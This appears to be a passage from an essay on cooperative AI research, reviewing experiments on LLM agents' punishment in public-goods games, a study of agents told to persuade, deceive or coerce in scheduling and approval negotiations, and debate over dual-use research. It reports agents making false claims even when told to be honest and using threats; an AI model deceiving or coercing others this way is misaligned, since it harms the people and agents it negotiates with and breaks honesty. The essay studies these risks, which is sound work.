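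People in a similar experiment used 1.66 punishments for every reward. All the models punished less often than they rewarded, using between 0 and 0.88 punishments per reward. Yet groups running on Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, slightly more than the 18.3 that people contributed. Groups running on o1-mini, a model trained to reason at length, contributed 5.4.

The Llama agents appeared to cooperate with hardly any coercion, but this is weak evidence that punishment is unnecessary, because no agent in those groups was a free rider by the researchers' standard and so there was little to punish. Newer models are also less generous. Tewolde and colleagues found that recent models almost always defected in one-off games, whether or not they reasoned first, and only the older GPT-4o often cooperated.

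When models do punish, they may do it badly. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), agents in a similar game punished the members who contributed *more*, and the option to punish didn't increase cooperation for models of any size. Revenge doesn't explain the pattern, since the punishment an agent received in one round had almost no correlation with what it dealt out in the next, and the models with the strongest pattern already showed it in the first round. These agents could hurt each other but didn't know how to use punishment to get what they wanted. Learning to target it better might well make them more cooperative, but would also make them better able to coerce others.

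### Threats between AI agents

Hatz and coauthors believe their paper, *Inter-Agent Influence*, is the first study specifically of coercion between AI agents. In the scheduling test, an agent scored 1 for its preferred slot, 0.5 for an acceptable one, and 0 for an inconvenient one or no meeting.

| Instruction | Got preferred slot | No meeting |
|---|---|---|
| **Persuade** | 36.3% | 34.9% |
| **Deceive** | 69.7% | 13.4% |
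| **Coerce** | 53.5% | 44.7% |

Coercive agents often got their preferred slot, but nearly as often there was no meeting. On average, a coercive agent scored about 0.54, hardly more than the 0.5 it would have got by always accepting a compromise. Many talks failed because Claude Sonnet 4.6, as the target, offered a compromise and the coercive agent held out for more. Agents told to coerce had fewer turns than the others, so some of these talks might have succeeded with more time. Both users would have preferred a compromise to no meeting, so this is a cooperation failure in Clifton's sense, though a very mild one.

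The study also shows that these abilities are hard to separate even for measurement. In the approval tests, agents made false claims in 57% of the runs where they were told to persuade honestly and in 42% of the runs where they were told to coerce. Threats nearly always came with arguments. When a target gave in, Smith, Guo and colleagues could rarely tell whether the threat, the argument or a lie was the reason.

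### Whether these abilities will arrive anyway

The beginner's guide *Cooperative AI* endorses the field's usual defence, which is that other people are already developing the dangerous abilities, so the field's task is to steer them. This defence clearly has some merit, since the companies that built the models in the scheduling test didn't need a theory of cooperation to produce agents that lie and threaten effectively.

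But the defence that companies will develop an ability anyway applies to its benefits as well as its harms. A researcher who develops the ability a year earlier can take credit for only one extra year of benefits, and is responsible for one extra year of harms. This leaves no special reason to work on the ability itself, but it does leave a reason to work on things the companies would neglect, such as tests for coercion, defences against deception, or mechanisms that protect outsiders. The foundation's policy also favours neglected work, because it gives priority to improvements that would be unlikely without its support.

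The defence that an ability would have developed anyway is weakest for abilities that models aren't gaining on their own. Language models are already good at deception, but the tests suggest that they are bad at punishing the right agents and enforcing norms. Researchers who improve these abilities for the sake of cooperation can't use that defence without evidence that companies are working on them.

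A commenter on the beginner's guide suggested surrogate goals as a promising candidate for differential progress. They only make a carried-out threat harmless to the target, so nobody has to separate promises from threats. Oesterheld and colleagues found that their three-prompt method had little or no effect on models' scores on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, so it seems possible to change how a model responds to threats without much affecting its other abilities. But convincing the threatener that the surrogate goal is real still takes credible commitment or verification, which threateners can use too.

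Smith, Guo and colleagues published their code and data. Developers can use them to check whether a new model makes threats and train it to stop, but someone who wanted a more coercive agent could also use them to train one.
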